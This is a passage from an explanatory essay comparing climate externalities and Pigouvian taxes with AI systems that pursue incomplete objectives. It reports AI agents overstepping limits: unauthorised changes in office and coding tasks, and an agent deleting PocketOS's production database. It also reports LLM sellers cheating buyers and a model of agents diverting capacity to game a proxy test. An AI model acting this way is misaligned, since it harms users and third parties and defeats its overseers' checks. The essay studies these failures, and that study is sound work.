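which is x + ty minus a constant that doesn't affect their choice. If t is 1, this is welfare itself apart from the constant, and they stop at 7.07 of each. The Pigouvian tax has added the missing term to their objective. The €20 tax on the town's generators worked the same way. It changed their profit from PQ − C(Q) to PQ − C(Q) − 20Q, and 20Q was exactly the climate damage.

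The effect of a tax also depends on what the government taxes. At the best point in the example, one more unit of output reduces climate by one unit. A flat tax of 1 on each unit of output would cancel the producers' entire gain from it, so they wouldn't care whether they produced 10 units or none. With a slightly lower tax, they would still produce 10. A flat tax on electricity worked in the town because the generators' own costs rose with output.

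The government also needs the right value of t. If it charges 0.5, the economy ends at an output of 8.94 and a climate of 4.47. If it charges 2, those numbers are reversed. Welfare is 13.42 in both cases, which is better than the 10 reached with no charge but slightly worse than at the start. Only a charge between 0.58 and 1.73 improves on the starting point. The top of that range is three times the bottom, and published estimates of the social cost of carbon differ by much more than that. The numbers here are invented, but the example shows that adding the right term to an objective with the wrong weight can still leave people worse off than before.

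Before anyone can choose a weight for the climate, somebody has to notice that it matters and find a way to measure each emitter's effect on it. This work is largely done for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but the designer of a household robot may not know what is in the house. A Pigouvian tax corrects a known omission, so an equivalent penalty in the robot's objective wouldn't protect a vase that the designer hadn't thought of.

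### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed two other remedies. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in welfare. If the economy started at (3, 7), with resources lying idle, it could raise output to 7.14 without changing the climate, and welfare would rise from 10 to 14.14. From (5, 8.66) it could not improve, because more output would need resources that now maintain the climate. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

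In the other, people keep updating the proxy. They include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra welfare from a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the example, this is 1/(2x) for output and 1/(2y) for the climate. At the start it is 0.1 for output and 0.058 for the climate, so people should tell the robot to raise output. The two are equal when output reaches 7.07, and beyond that point people should stop the robot or tell it to improve the climate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that frequent updates of this kind produce steady gains. Combining updates with the first remedy leads to the best possible state.

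The proof assumes that the robot wastes nothing. A robot that might destroy a great deal of an attribute omitted from its objective for a tiny gain in the proxy is safe only if people switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond. Climate change violates this condition because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. In the model, the person who updates the objective also bears all the losses, so she has a strong reason to act. When the losses fall on other people, she may leave the objective as it is.

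### How much a designer has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information a safe objective would need if the AI pursuing it were extremely capable. They studied objectives that score an agent only on outcomes, not ones that score its actions directly, for example on how closely those actions imitate a person's.

A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective could rearrange the whole world to suit it, and very few arrangements would suit people. The danger in this model therefore comes from competence. Let V be the lowest acceptable performance, and let ε be roughly the performance to expect from maximising an unrelated objective. Let p be the highest chance a capable agent has, averaged over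 possible environments, of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for. To keep performance at V or above, the objective has to contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about what people value. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

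If V is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the answer is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the part in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and that rarity can amount to only a few bits even when each outcome takes terabytes to describe. Nobody has measured it, so the theorem doesn't show whether specifying a safe objective is feasible in practice.

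The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays large in a second version, where groups of similar outcomes share a value. Human preferences probably have more structure than that, since a person who objects to one kind of damage usually objects to others.

They also proved that using an AI agent can be better than having no AI, even if its objective contains very little information, as long as designers limit how hard the agent pursues that objective. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". In the output and climate example, an economy that stops anywhere between 5 and 8.66 is better off than when it started. Developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself. This also limits what the system can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues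 suggest that agents keep learning what people want while they work. They note that companies often deploy AI systems that have stopped learning and do not explicitly maximise anything, and it is an open question whether such systems carry the same risk.

A broken vase is not a catastrophe, and the same researchers later proposed a scale for distinguishing lesser harms from catastrophic ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the value that people would enjoy if no one deployed the agent. Anything lower is detrimental. The other end of the scale is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in a random arrangement. The closer an agent brings the world to that end, the more it undoes what people have built. The researchers do not use the worst possible outcome as the far end because the AI they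 worry about isn't malicious. They compare it to people who cut down a rainforest and harm the animals without meaning to, which is close to Pigou's idea of incidental harm.

### Side effects in deployed agents

Companies now sell AI agents that work in people's email accounts, calendars and files, and researchers have begun to count the side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, and a program compared the list with what the agent did. For example, a user might ask an agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent might also add a comment to an internal ticket. The agents met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. They also made unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, which a test that checked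 only the goal would have missed.

Part of the 12.8% comes from how the researchers scored ambiguous requests. For these, they automatically counted the goal as met and treated any change the agent made before asking a question as unauthorised. In the 156 tasks with clear requests, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs. The test also measured whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful, and many may have been trivial. Differences between models suggest that side effects are not an inevitable result of completing tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

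Coding agents have more opportunities to do damage. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access and examined the effects in the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of these, the harm reached beyond the agent's project. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code.

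People mostly report disasters, so these figures cannot show how often agents cause damage. The causes only partly fit the theory. In 50 of the 290 reports, the model understood the task but went beyond its scope, much like the robot with the vase. Other failures were plain incompetence, as when one agent wiped an entire drive because it misplaced the quotation marks in a command. Agents in these reports damaged things their users never mentioned, but the reports don't establish that they did so by pursuing an incomplete objective too well.

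In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Two months earlier, a coding agent running on an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the hosting service did not ask for confirmation, and the latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The rental firms lost every reservation made after that backup. PocketOS was harmed by an agent it had chosen to use, but the people who had booked the cars had no part in that decision.

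## Is the market an optimiser with the wrong objective?

The customers who lost their bookings in the PocketOS outage were in much the same position as a farmer who loses crops because distant power stations burn coal. Some AI researchers take the comparison much further and describe the fossil fuel industry itself as an AI system with a badly chosen objective. Their argument has five steps:

1. Firms maximise profit.
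2. Together, they act as a powerful optimiser.
3. Profit leaves out climate damage.
4. This omission is like the mistake of a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete objective.
5. Lessons about markets therefore apply to AI, and lessons about AI apply to markets.

Few economists would dispute that profit leaves out climate damage wherever nobody charges for it. The other steps are more doubtful.

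### Russell and Eckersley

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, has made this comparison. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he told John Thornhill of the Financial Times, in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. Russell said that people gave the industry the fixed objective of maximising its profit, "and it has won". He called it a machine with human components and argued that it had outwitted everyone else because it is "a sort of a superintelligent entity".

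In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) criticises the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. He thinks this is a mistake because people can rarely state what they want completely and correctly. He also uses "agent" for anything that perceives and acts, including corporations and thermostats, so an oil company can serve as an existing example of the problem. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* credits the analogy with fossil fuel companies to the computer designer Danny Hillis. A 2013 blog post, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, had already argued that profit-seeking firms add a lot of value, sometimes do serious harm, and are very good at getting what they need.

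Peter Eckersley, a co-founder of the AI Objectives Institute, made the more cautious claim on an online forum that some bad market outcomes "can be thought of as missing components of the objective function" that markets optimise. He wanted to work out whether and how to add the missing incentives, not to dismantle capitalism. He also warned that taxes, regulations and product labels can backfire through Goodhart's law. He thought the left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they start with different estimates of how often markets fail and how often officials make things worse.

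Russell was talking about an industry's profit, while Eckersley was talking about whatever a market as a whole optimises. Only Eckersley's description fits a competitive market.

### What a competitive market maximises

The town's competing coal-fired generators sell 40 megawatt-hours an hour at €60 and together gain €800. If a single company owned all the plants, it would sell less to keep the price up. Each extra megawatt-hour would bring in only 100 − 2Q, because selling more lowers the price of everything the company sells. The company would therefore stop where

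100 − 2Q = 20 + Q

which gives an output of about 26.7 megawatt-hours, a price of about €73 and a gain of about €1,067 an hour.

The competitive market maximises B(Q) − C(Q), the value of the electricity to its buyers minus the cost of generating it, rather than the generators' combined profit. Society's net benefit is B − C − D, where D is the climate damage.

| Quantity maximised | Output per hour | Net benefit to society per hour |
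|---|---|---|
| Value to buyers minus generating costs (competition) | 40 | €800 |
| The generators' combined profit (one owner) | 26.7 | €889 |
| Value minus generating costs and climate damage | 30 | €900 |

Eckersley's description fits the competitive market well because D is the missing component. Russell's fits badly because a single machine that controlled the town's coal power and cared only about profit would emit less than the competitive market does, and even less than the efficient amount. The economist Robert Solow made a similar point in 1974 when he called the monopolist the conservationist's friend. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, also restricts output to increase profits.

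Many fossil fuel producers have goals other than profit. State-owned companies pump more than half of the world's oil, and governments also use them to create jobs or provide cheap fuel at home. Hart and Zingales argued that even private shareholders may want something besides money. But a state-owned company that sells petrol below cost does more climate damage than one that maximises profit, so giving up the profit motive would not by itself protect the climate.

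What markets optimise leaves out more than climate damage. B measures what people will pay, so a person with no money adds nothing to it. People also pay for things that harm them. *A market is a neural network*, an essay comparing the two systems, observes that markets have supplied opium and tobacco as readily as food and clothing, and that they will keep testing new products until they find the ones people can't stop buying.

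### The "source code" objection

Another forum user replied to Eckersley that a market is just a group of people who trade voluntarily, each for their own reasons, and has no source code in which anyone could set an objective. On this view, bad outcomes arise because people pursuing their own interests can find it difficult or impossible to reach a Pareto efficient result, even though nobody gave them the wrong goal.

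The ten countries that can each cut their emissions show what this means. A country loses 50 by cutting, whatever the others do. An observer could therefore describe all ten as a single optimiser that maximises

−50n

where n is the number of countries that cut. This predicts their behaviour perfectly, because the expression is highest when n is zero and no country cuts. But none of the countries has −50n as its goal, and all of them would be better off if n were ten. The formula only summarises how their separate interests combine, so nobody can fix the problem by finding the formula and rewriting it.

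People can change a market's "objective", even though the objection is right about where it comes from. The €20 tax changed what the town's market maximised from B − C to B − C − D. Tax, property and liability laws thus play part of the role that a reward function plays in AI. The large difference is that an AI developer can change a reward function in an afternoon, whereas a carbon tax has to get through a parliament, and the people who would pay it have votes and lobbyists. No parliament governs the whole world market, so countries can still free-ride.

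The objection also makes AI systems sound simpler than they are. A designer does write down the objective of a robot that earns points for moving a box. Developers of a large neural network also write down a training objective, but training adjusts billions of numbers, and no one can reliably tell from those numbers what the finished system will try to do. According to *A market is a neural network*, such networks do not seem to be agents but can contain things that behave like agents, just as markets contain firms. The essay gives the example of Volkswagen, which used software to cheat the emissions test.

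One reader rejected the essay's analogy because a trained network can deal with inputs it has never seen, while a market needs feedback to find the right quantity of a new product. The author replied that markets do adapt to new conditions, but are always in training. The author also admits that the analogy is sketchy and omits externalities, which are the reason for comparing markets with misspecified AI.

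### Hayek on prices

The economist Friedrich Hayek would have objected to the idea that a market optimises something. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is "not given to anyone in its totality". If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing which happened. Each draws on local knowledge of how to manage with less.

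Hayek later distinguished a market from an organisation such as a household or a firm, which has one set of goals and can rank them. A market lets people with conflicting goals cooperate without agreeing on a ranking. On this account, it is a mistake to ask what the market's objective is, and a planner who tried to write it down would be claiming knowledge that nobody has.

But prices carry no information about harm that nobody charges for, as Hayek accepted. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he gave deforestation and factory smoke as examples of harm that the price system cannot handle, and wrote that people must find some substitute for prices in such cases.

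A carbon tax works through prices, the mechanism Hayek described. The paper mill and the cement works needed to know only the tax and their own costs. His warning about the limits of central knowledge still applies to the size of the tax, because an official has to choose it from widely differing estimates of the damage.

Russell starts from AI and reaches a conclusion close to Hayek's. He thinks that designers can't write down everything people want because that information is in people, not the machine. He proposes a machine that starts out uncertain about human preferences and learns about them from what people do while it works. Prices also pass on information about what people want, though the wishes of the rich affect them more.

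### Was the omission a mistake?

Russell said that "we" set the industry up with profit as its objective. This is partly true, because legislatures created the modern company. In 1844 Britain made companies easy to form, and in 1855 it generally limited shareholders' liability for company debts. Lawmakers at the time could not have known that coal would warm the planet, so leaving climate damage out of the objective was an honest oversight at first, like a designer's failure to think of the vase.

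Leaving climate damage out of fossil fuel prices did not remain an honest mistake for long. In November 1965, scientific advisers to President Lyndon Johnson warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate by 2000. The historian Benjamin Franta (2018) discovered that, within days, Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, described the warning at the industry's annual meeting.

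Exxon then did its own research. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) collected the global warming projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted warming of 0.20 °C per decade, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists correctly expected that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

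ExxonMobil's advertising expressed more doubt about climate change than its internal documents and research papers did. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined 187 documents from 1977 to 2014. About 80% of the internal documents and research papers that took a position acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people. Of the company's paid articles in the New York Times, 12% acknowledged this and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil has disputed these studies and accused the researchers of selecting evidence to suit their case. It also points out that its scientists published much of their work in journals.

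That last point weakens both the charge of secrecy against the company and Russell's claim that the industry "outwitted" everyone. Governments had the same science, often earlier. The companies did not need to hide the facts if they could make voters and politicians unsure of them. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, argued publicly that the science was too uncertain to justify emission cuts, although its own technical advisers had told it in 1995 that the basic science of human influence on the climate "cannot be denied".

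### Has the industry won?

Companies also lobbied legislators directly. The sociologist Robert Brulle (2018) found that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016. The fossil fuel, transport and electricity industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

Spending on lobbying does not prove influence, but Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated its effect on the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have created a national permit system. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Meng and Rode used share prices and bets on the bill's prospects to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from it, then compared this with what each company spent on lobbying. Both sides lobbied, but the expected losers' spending was more effective, and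 overall the lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode valued the expected climate damage from that change at $60 billion, compared with the roughly $700 million spent on lobbying.

Lobbyists have also shaped what politicians believe about costs. Franta (2022) showed that economists hired by the American oil industry from the 1990s on produced studies that exaggerated the cost of climate policies and ignored their benefits. A company's public support for a carbon price can also be a tactic. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that a carbon tax would never happen but that backing it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position.

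These findings support a modest version of the claim that "it has won". The industry delayed carbon pricing in the United States, and the world's average carbon price, spread over all emissions, is still only about $6 a tonne. But lobbying lowered one bill's chances by 13 points, from little better than even, which does not look like the work of a superintelligence. Ordinary economics also explains the result, because a coal company with hundreds of millions of euros at stake will pay for lobbyists and nobody will pay for them to avoid 6 cents of damage.

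The industry has not acted as a single optimiser, either. BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips belonged to a coalition that supported a permit system while other oil companies fought it. Cheap natural gas drove several American coal companies into bankruptcy, which a single optimiser in charge of both fuels would probably have avoided. Britain, where the coal age began, closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Much of the resistance to carbon prices has come from people who buy fuel, such as the protesters in France. Industry deception doesn't explain all of this resistance, because some drivers understood the tax and didn't want to pay it.

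### Direct and social alignment

If an oil company knows about the damage and carries on, its objective is not a mistake from its owners' point of view. Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment, in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), fits this case. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to other people, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

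In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a system to recommend posts on a social network and tells it to maximise engagement. The system also makes users more politically polarised. Whether this is a failure of direct or social alignment depends only on what Mark wants. If the polarisation dismays him, he has given the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and does nothing, the system does what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

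Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three tasks. The operator has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system and get the system to carry it out. An oil company can manage all three. Its shareholders want a good return, they pay the executives partly in shares, and the executives find and sell oil. Nothing in this chain is broken, so improving it would only make the company better at selling oil. (A pension fund that owns part of every large company is an exception. It may lose more from damage to its farms and insurers than it gains from its oil shares.)

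At least since the 1960s, the fossil fuel industry has therefore been a good example of social misalignment rather than of a designer who failed to say what he meant. The two failures need different remedies. Mark will fix his own system if it dismays him, but otherwise someone else has to make him. For that, Korinek and Balwit suggest the same tools that economists propose for pollution, including taxes and prohibitions.

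Their account also shows why "society's goals" is a difficult standard. Arrow proved in 1950 that any voting rule that always turns people's separate rankings into a consistent ranking for society must either break some basic requirement of fairness or make one person a dictator. Korinek and Balwit therefore require only a partial ranking. A society may agree that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about B and C. A system is socially misaligned if it acts against the part of the ranking that people agree on.

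Nearly every government has agreed that less warming is better than more, but they have not agreed on who should cut emissions or how much to charge per tonne. A world heading for 2.8 °C is therefore misaligned by this test, but the test can't determine whether a government should charge $50 or $190.

Korinek and Balwit also use "externality" more broadly than most economists who study pollution. They include the fall in wages when AI replaces workers, although they note that this effect works through prices. Under the narrower definition, this loss is a matter of distribution, like the old baker's loss to a cheaper rival.

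### Corporations and superintelligence

In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology billionaires who fear a ruthless superintelligence are really describing capitalism, and have created "a devil in their own image". Scott Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts that capitalism and a superintelligence are both non-human optimisers and will resemble each other in some ways. Facebook's staff, for instance, know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander denies that the resemblance shows that fears about AI are absurd. He argues that a fusion power plant would work much like a star, but this doesn't mean engineers will never build one. Some of his readers replied that Chiang was attacking capitalism, not trying to prove AI safe.

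A market may pursue the wrong objective, as a misspecified AI would, without being as capable as a superintelligent one. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, on Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a company the size of Microsoft could have done if it had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010. It could have chosen its best player, but thousands of weaker players could not have made her much stronger. In 2016, a computer program beat one of the best players in the world. In a real game of chess in 1999, Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of expert advisers.

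Companies do far better when they can divide up the work. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between intelligence that is superior in speed, in quality or through the collective effort of many minds. Companies come closest to the collective kind, since one firm can design every part of a smartphone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

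Oil companies can still do harm despite these limits, because lobbying is work they can divide among many people. But the limits make the companies easier to understand and resist. Historians can read employees' memos, and courts can question executives. The people inside a company also have consciences, families and other interests. Exxon's scientists, for example, published their results even though these were awkward for the business.

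In an earlier post, *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander described how those human limits might disappear. In his example, a battery company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change is profitable. By the end, hardly anyone is left in the company who wants anything except profit, and only its customers and shareholders still connect it to human wishes. The comparison between companies and AI therefore becomes more accurate as companies hand over decisions to AI. Today's oil companies are weak evidence about how such a company would behave, because people still run them.

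### Differences between climate change and AI risk

A lesson from one problem may not apply to the other, even if the two have the same structure. Harm from AI ranges from a lost file to the loss of human control over powerful systems, which Russell fears but which has not happened.

| | Climate damage | Current AI side effects | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people who neither sold nor burned the fuel | Often the user, sometimes third parties | Everyone, including the developer |
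| Speed | Decades | Seconds to days | Unknown, possibly fast |
| Reversibility | Very slow | Often possible, if there are backups | Perhaps impossible |
| Who can correct it | Governments acting together | The developer or the user | People, only while the system lets them |

PocketOS had a strong reason to change how it used agents because it lost its own data, whereas a coal plant's emissions mostly harm people other than its owner. Companies will therefore tend to fix the AI failures that hurt their customers and neglect the ones that hurt strangers, just as carmakers made reliable engines long before they made clean ones.

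Even a developer who expects to die in an AI catastrophe has too little reason to be careful if he counts only the risk to himself, because he leaves out almost all of the harm. Suppose that releasing a system would earn him $10 million but have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everybody. If he values his life at $10 million, the risk to himself costs him $1,000. If other lives are worth an average of only $1 million each, the risk to 8 billion people costs $800 billion. The numbers are invented, but the gap between private and social cost is larger than for any coal plant.

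Every correction to climate policy so far has been slow. Thirty years passed between the warning to President Johnson and the first binding emission targets in the Kyoto negotiations, and the delay was harmful but not fatal. The novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI", but a fast system might do its damage before a parliament could meet, which makes it more important to act in advance. That is harder to justify when the harm is a forecast. Researchers can measure the warming so far, but they have no record of a superintelligence from which to estimate the harm it would do.

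AI also has the advantage that a government would have far fewer firms to supervise, at least until others learn to build equally powerful systems. Only a small number of companies train the most capable models, whereas emissions come from a vast number of sources.

### Machines that ask first

Russell's remedy shows where the comparison breaks down. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person it serves. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 1. If it lets her stop it, she will allow the action when it is good and prevent it when it is bad, so the expected value is 5. A robot whose only objective is to serve her interests therefore gains by leaving her in control. The gain depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that was sure the action was worth 10 would expect no benefit from asking. The gain also depends on her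 knowing what is good for her.

By the same reasoning, a coal company has no reason to ask anybody's permission. If burning another load of coal earns its owner €20,000 and does €50,000 of damage to other people, she may know both figures exactly, but asking them would cost her the €20,000. Russell notes that a company's owner, unlike a robot, has interests of her own.

More uncertainty therefore can't help with the coal company as it does with the robot. A tax of €50,000 would stop her from burning the coal, but she would still have no interest in the victims' welfare. A well-behaved robot that served only her wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would ask her whether to burn the coal and she would say yes. Russell lists how a machine should weigh several people's interests as an open problem.

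## Pricing the harm done by AI agents

Computer scientists have tried the economist's remedy, a Pigouvian tax, on AI agents that each learn to maximise their own reward.

### A tax set by another agent

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, a paper they have since revised, built a system in which one agent taxes the others. The name stands for "Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax". They define an externality as an effect of an agent's actions on others that its own reward does not reflect, and measure it as

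E = Q(all agents act for the best) − Q(one agent deviates, the rest act for the best)

where Q is the sum of all the agents' rewards, now and later.

They illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. A lone defection lowers the total from 6 to 4, so E is 2. With a tax of 2 on defecting, an agent facing a cooperator earns 2 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Facing a defector, it earns −1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

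However, a tax set equal to E can be too low. A Pigouvian tax would charge the defector for the harm to the other agent, which is 3. E is smaller because it subtracts the defector's own gain of 1. In the example of ten countries that can each cut their emissions, a country that drops out of a full agreement gains 50 and harms the others by 90, so E is 40. A tax of 40 would not keep that country in the agreement because it would still gain by leaving, so the tax should be set at the full harm of 90.

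The flaw matters less in practice because the system learns its tax rates by trial and error. A "tax planner" observes the whole environment and everything the other agents do. At each step it takes a percentage of each agent's reward and pays out allowances from the proceeds. Its own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, so it learns rates that raise the total. Hua and colleagues proved that the best planner's taxes match their formula qualitatively, but the proof leaves out how the agents influence one another.

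One of the two games used to test the planner was Escape Room, in which an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and loses 1 for any other move. The best total is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller needed, and 8 with three agents and two pullers. Without a tax, the agents failed completely because none of them gained by pulling the lever. With the planner, they quickly learned to reach the best total in a single step. The planner taxed the agent that escaped and rewarded the ones at the lever.

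In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and eventually stop growing, but cleaning earns nothing. Two agents with a planner came close to the highest possible total reward on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares. On an 18 × 25 map with five agents, one learned to clean full-time, two only picked apples and two did some of each. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance.

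No carbon regulator could copy this method. The planner receives each agent's reward directly from the game, so it has an exact measure of everyone's welfare in the same units. A regulator has to estimate what a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost a farmer in 2080 and weigh that against a driver's savings today. The planner can also replay the game many times with different taxes, but a government cannot rerun the climate to compare them.

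Even the planner's measure covers only the agents in the game. If a pesticide helped the apples grow but poisoned people outside the game, the planner would encourage spraying.

### Agents that run shops

Developers can train agents to consider the harm they do to a whole market, as an alternative to taxing that harm. Karten, Crow and Jin tried this in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) after finding that several language models bankrupted the shops they ran.

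In their first simulation, five firms sell the same product to 50 customers for 365 days. Each unit costs a firm $1, and overheads are $2 a day. Every customer sees the prices of a few firms, chosen at random, and buys from the cheapest. When customers saw three prices, firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and 87% went bankrupt. With GPT 5.4 the figure was 67%. The survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled at about twice the unit cost, and none failed. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the percentages are rough.

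Telling some firms never to sell below cost helped when customers saw only one price. When customers could compare all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed under every model, even if all five firms had the instruction.

Karten and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to keep its price steady. Before the training, none of the ordinary firms competing with it survived. Afterwards 68% did, because they no longer had to match prices below cost.

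The second simulation is a used-car market in which one cheat sells bad cars under several names and replaces any name whose reputation falls too low. Training raised the share of the cheat's listings that a buyer detected from 88% to 92%. It also raised the model's combined score for both markets from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38.

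That score is itself an incomplete objective, because it doesn't measure what customers pay. It combines price stability, fraud detection, profit and a component called "welfare", which measures how many firms survive. The trained firm kept its price near $2, twice its unit cost. Five firms that agreed to charge $2 could score very well, even though a competition authority would call them a cartel. A firm's loss when a rival undercuts it is also only pecuniary, like the old baker's. The stronger reason to prevent a price war in this simulation is that it ended in a monopoly.

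### Sellers who know more than their buyers

A car owner often can't tell whether her car needed an expensive repair, or whether the garage carried it out. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all run by GPT-5.1. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the sellers know which. A treatment that costs the seller $2 solves a small problem, and one that costs $6 solves either. Solving the problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets $1.60.

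When the agents met only once, sellers with no particular goal always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, so buyers stayed away and the market collapsed. A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the problem brought every buyer back. Sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers.

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, without the liability rule, competition lowered prices and most buyers returned. Sellers kept cheating, because buyers looked mainly at the price and ignored the sellers' incentives. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers raised total income when the sellers had no stated goal, but lowered it when the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff. These self-interested sellers and their buyers together earned about $15 a round, out of a possible $24, when buyers couldn't recognise them.

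Changing the sellers' instructions worked much better. When they were prompted to care only about fairness, or only about the joint payoff, most of the cheating stopped and the total rose to more than $21 a round. In an earlier experiment with people, sellers gave buyers with big problems the cheap treatment 73% of the time. In the same kind of market, GPT-5.1 did so almost every time by default, but only 2% of the time when told to be fair.

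An AI seller's owner chooses its instructions, and an owner who profits from cheating has no reason to ask for fairness. Making the seller better at pursuing its owner's goals, which Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, would therefore not help the buyers. The sellers that maximised the joint payoff also lost money, so real companies would not keep using that instruction for long.

The liability rule worked so well partly because the simulation enforced it perfectly, so sellers could not leave a problem unsolved. A real court awards damages only after somebody has proved what happened, and Erlei and Meub note that this kind of fraud is often impossible to prove.

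### Wages, prices and diverted capacity

Owners can lose too when their agents pursue something other than profit. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, has studied whether market prices discourage this. In the model by Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity A between useful work, a, and a task that only raises a proxy score, b. For example, it might spend b on passing a software test without writing software that works. The agent maximises

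mΠ(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

where Π is the firm's profit, m is the share of it that the firm can expect to keep, and ψ is the weight on the score. The constant b₀ determines how quickly the gain from further diversion shrinks. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity.

If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, so agents give up more profit with each further unit they divert. With the values Pinter uses in one example, halving a single firm's useful capacity raises the profit from an extra unit of that capacity by 59%. If all firms lose half, wages also fall and the increase is 74%.

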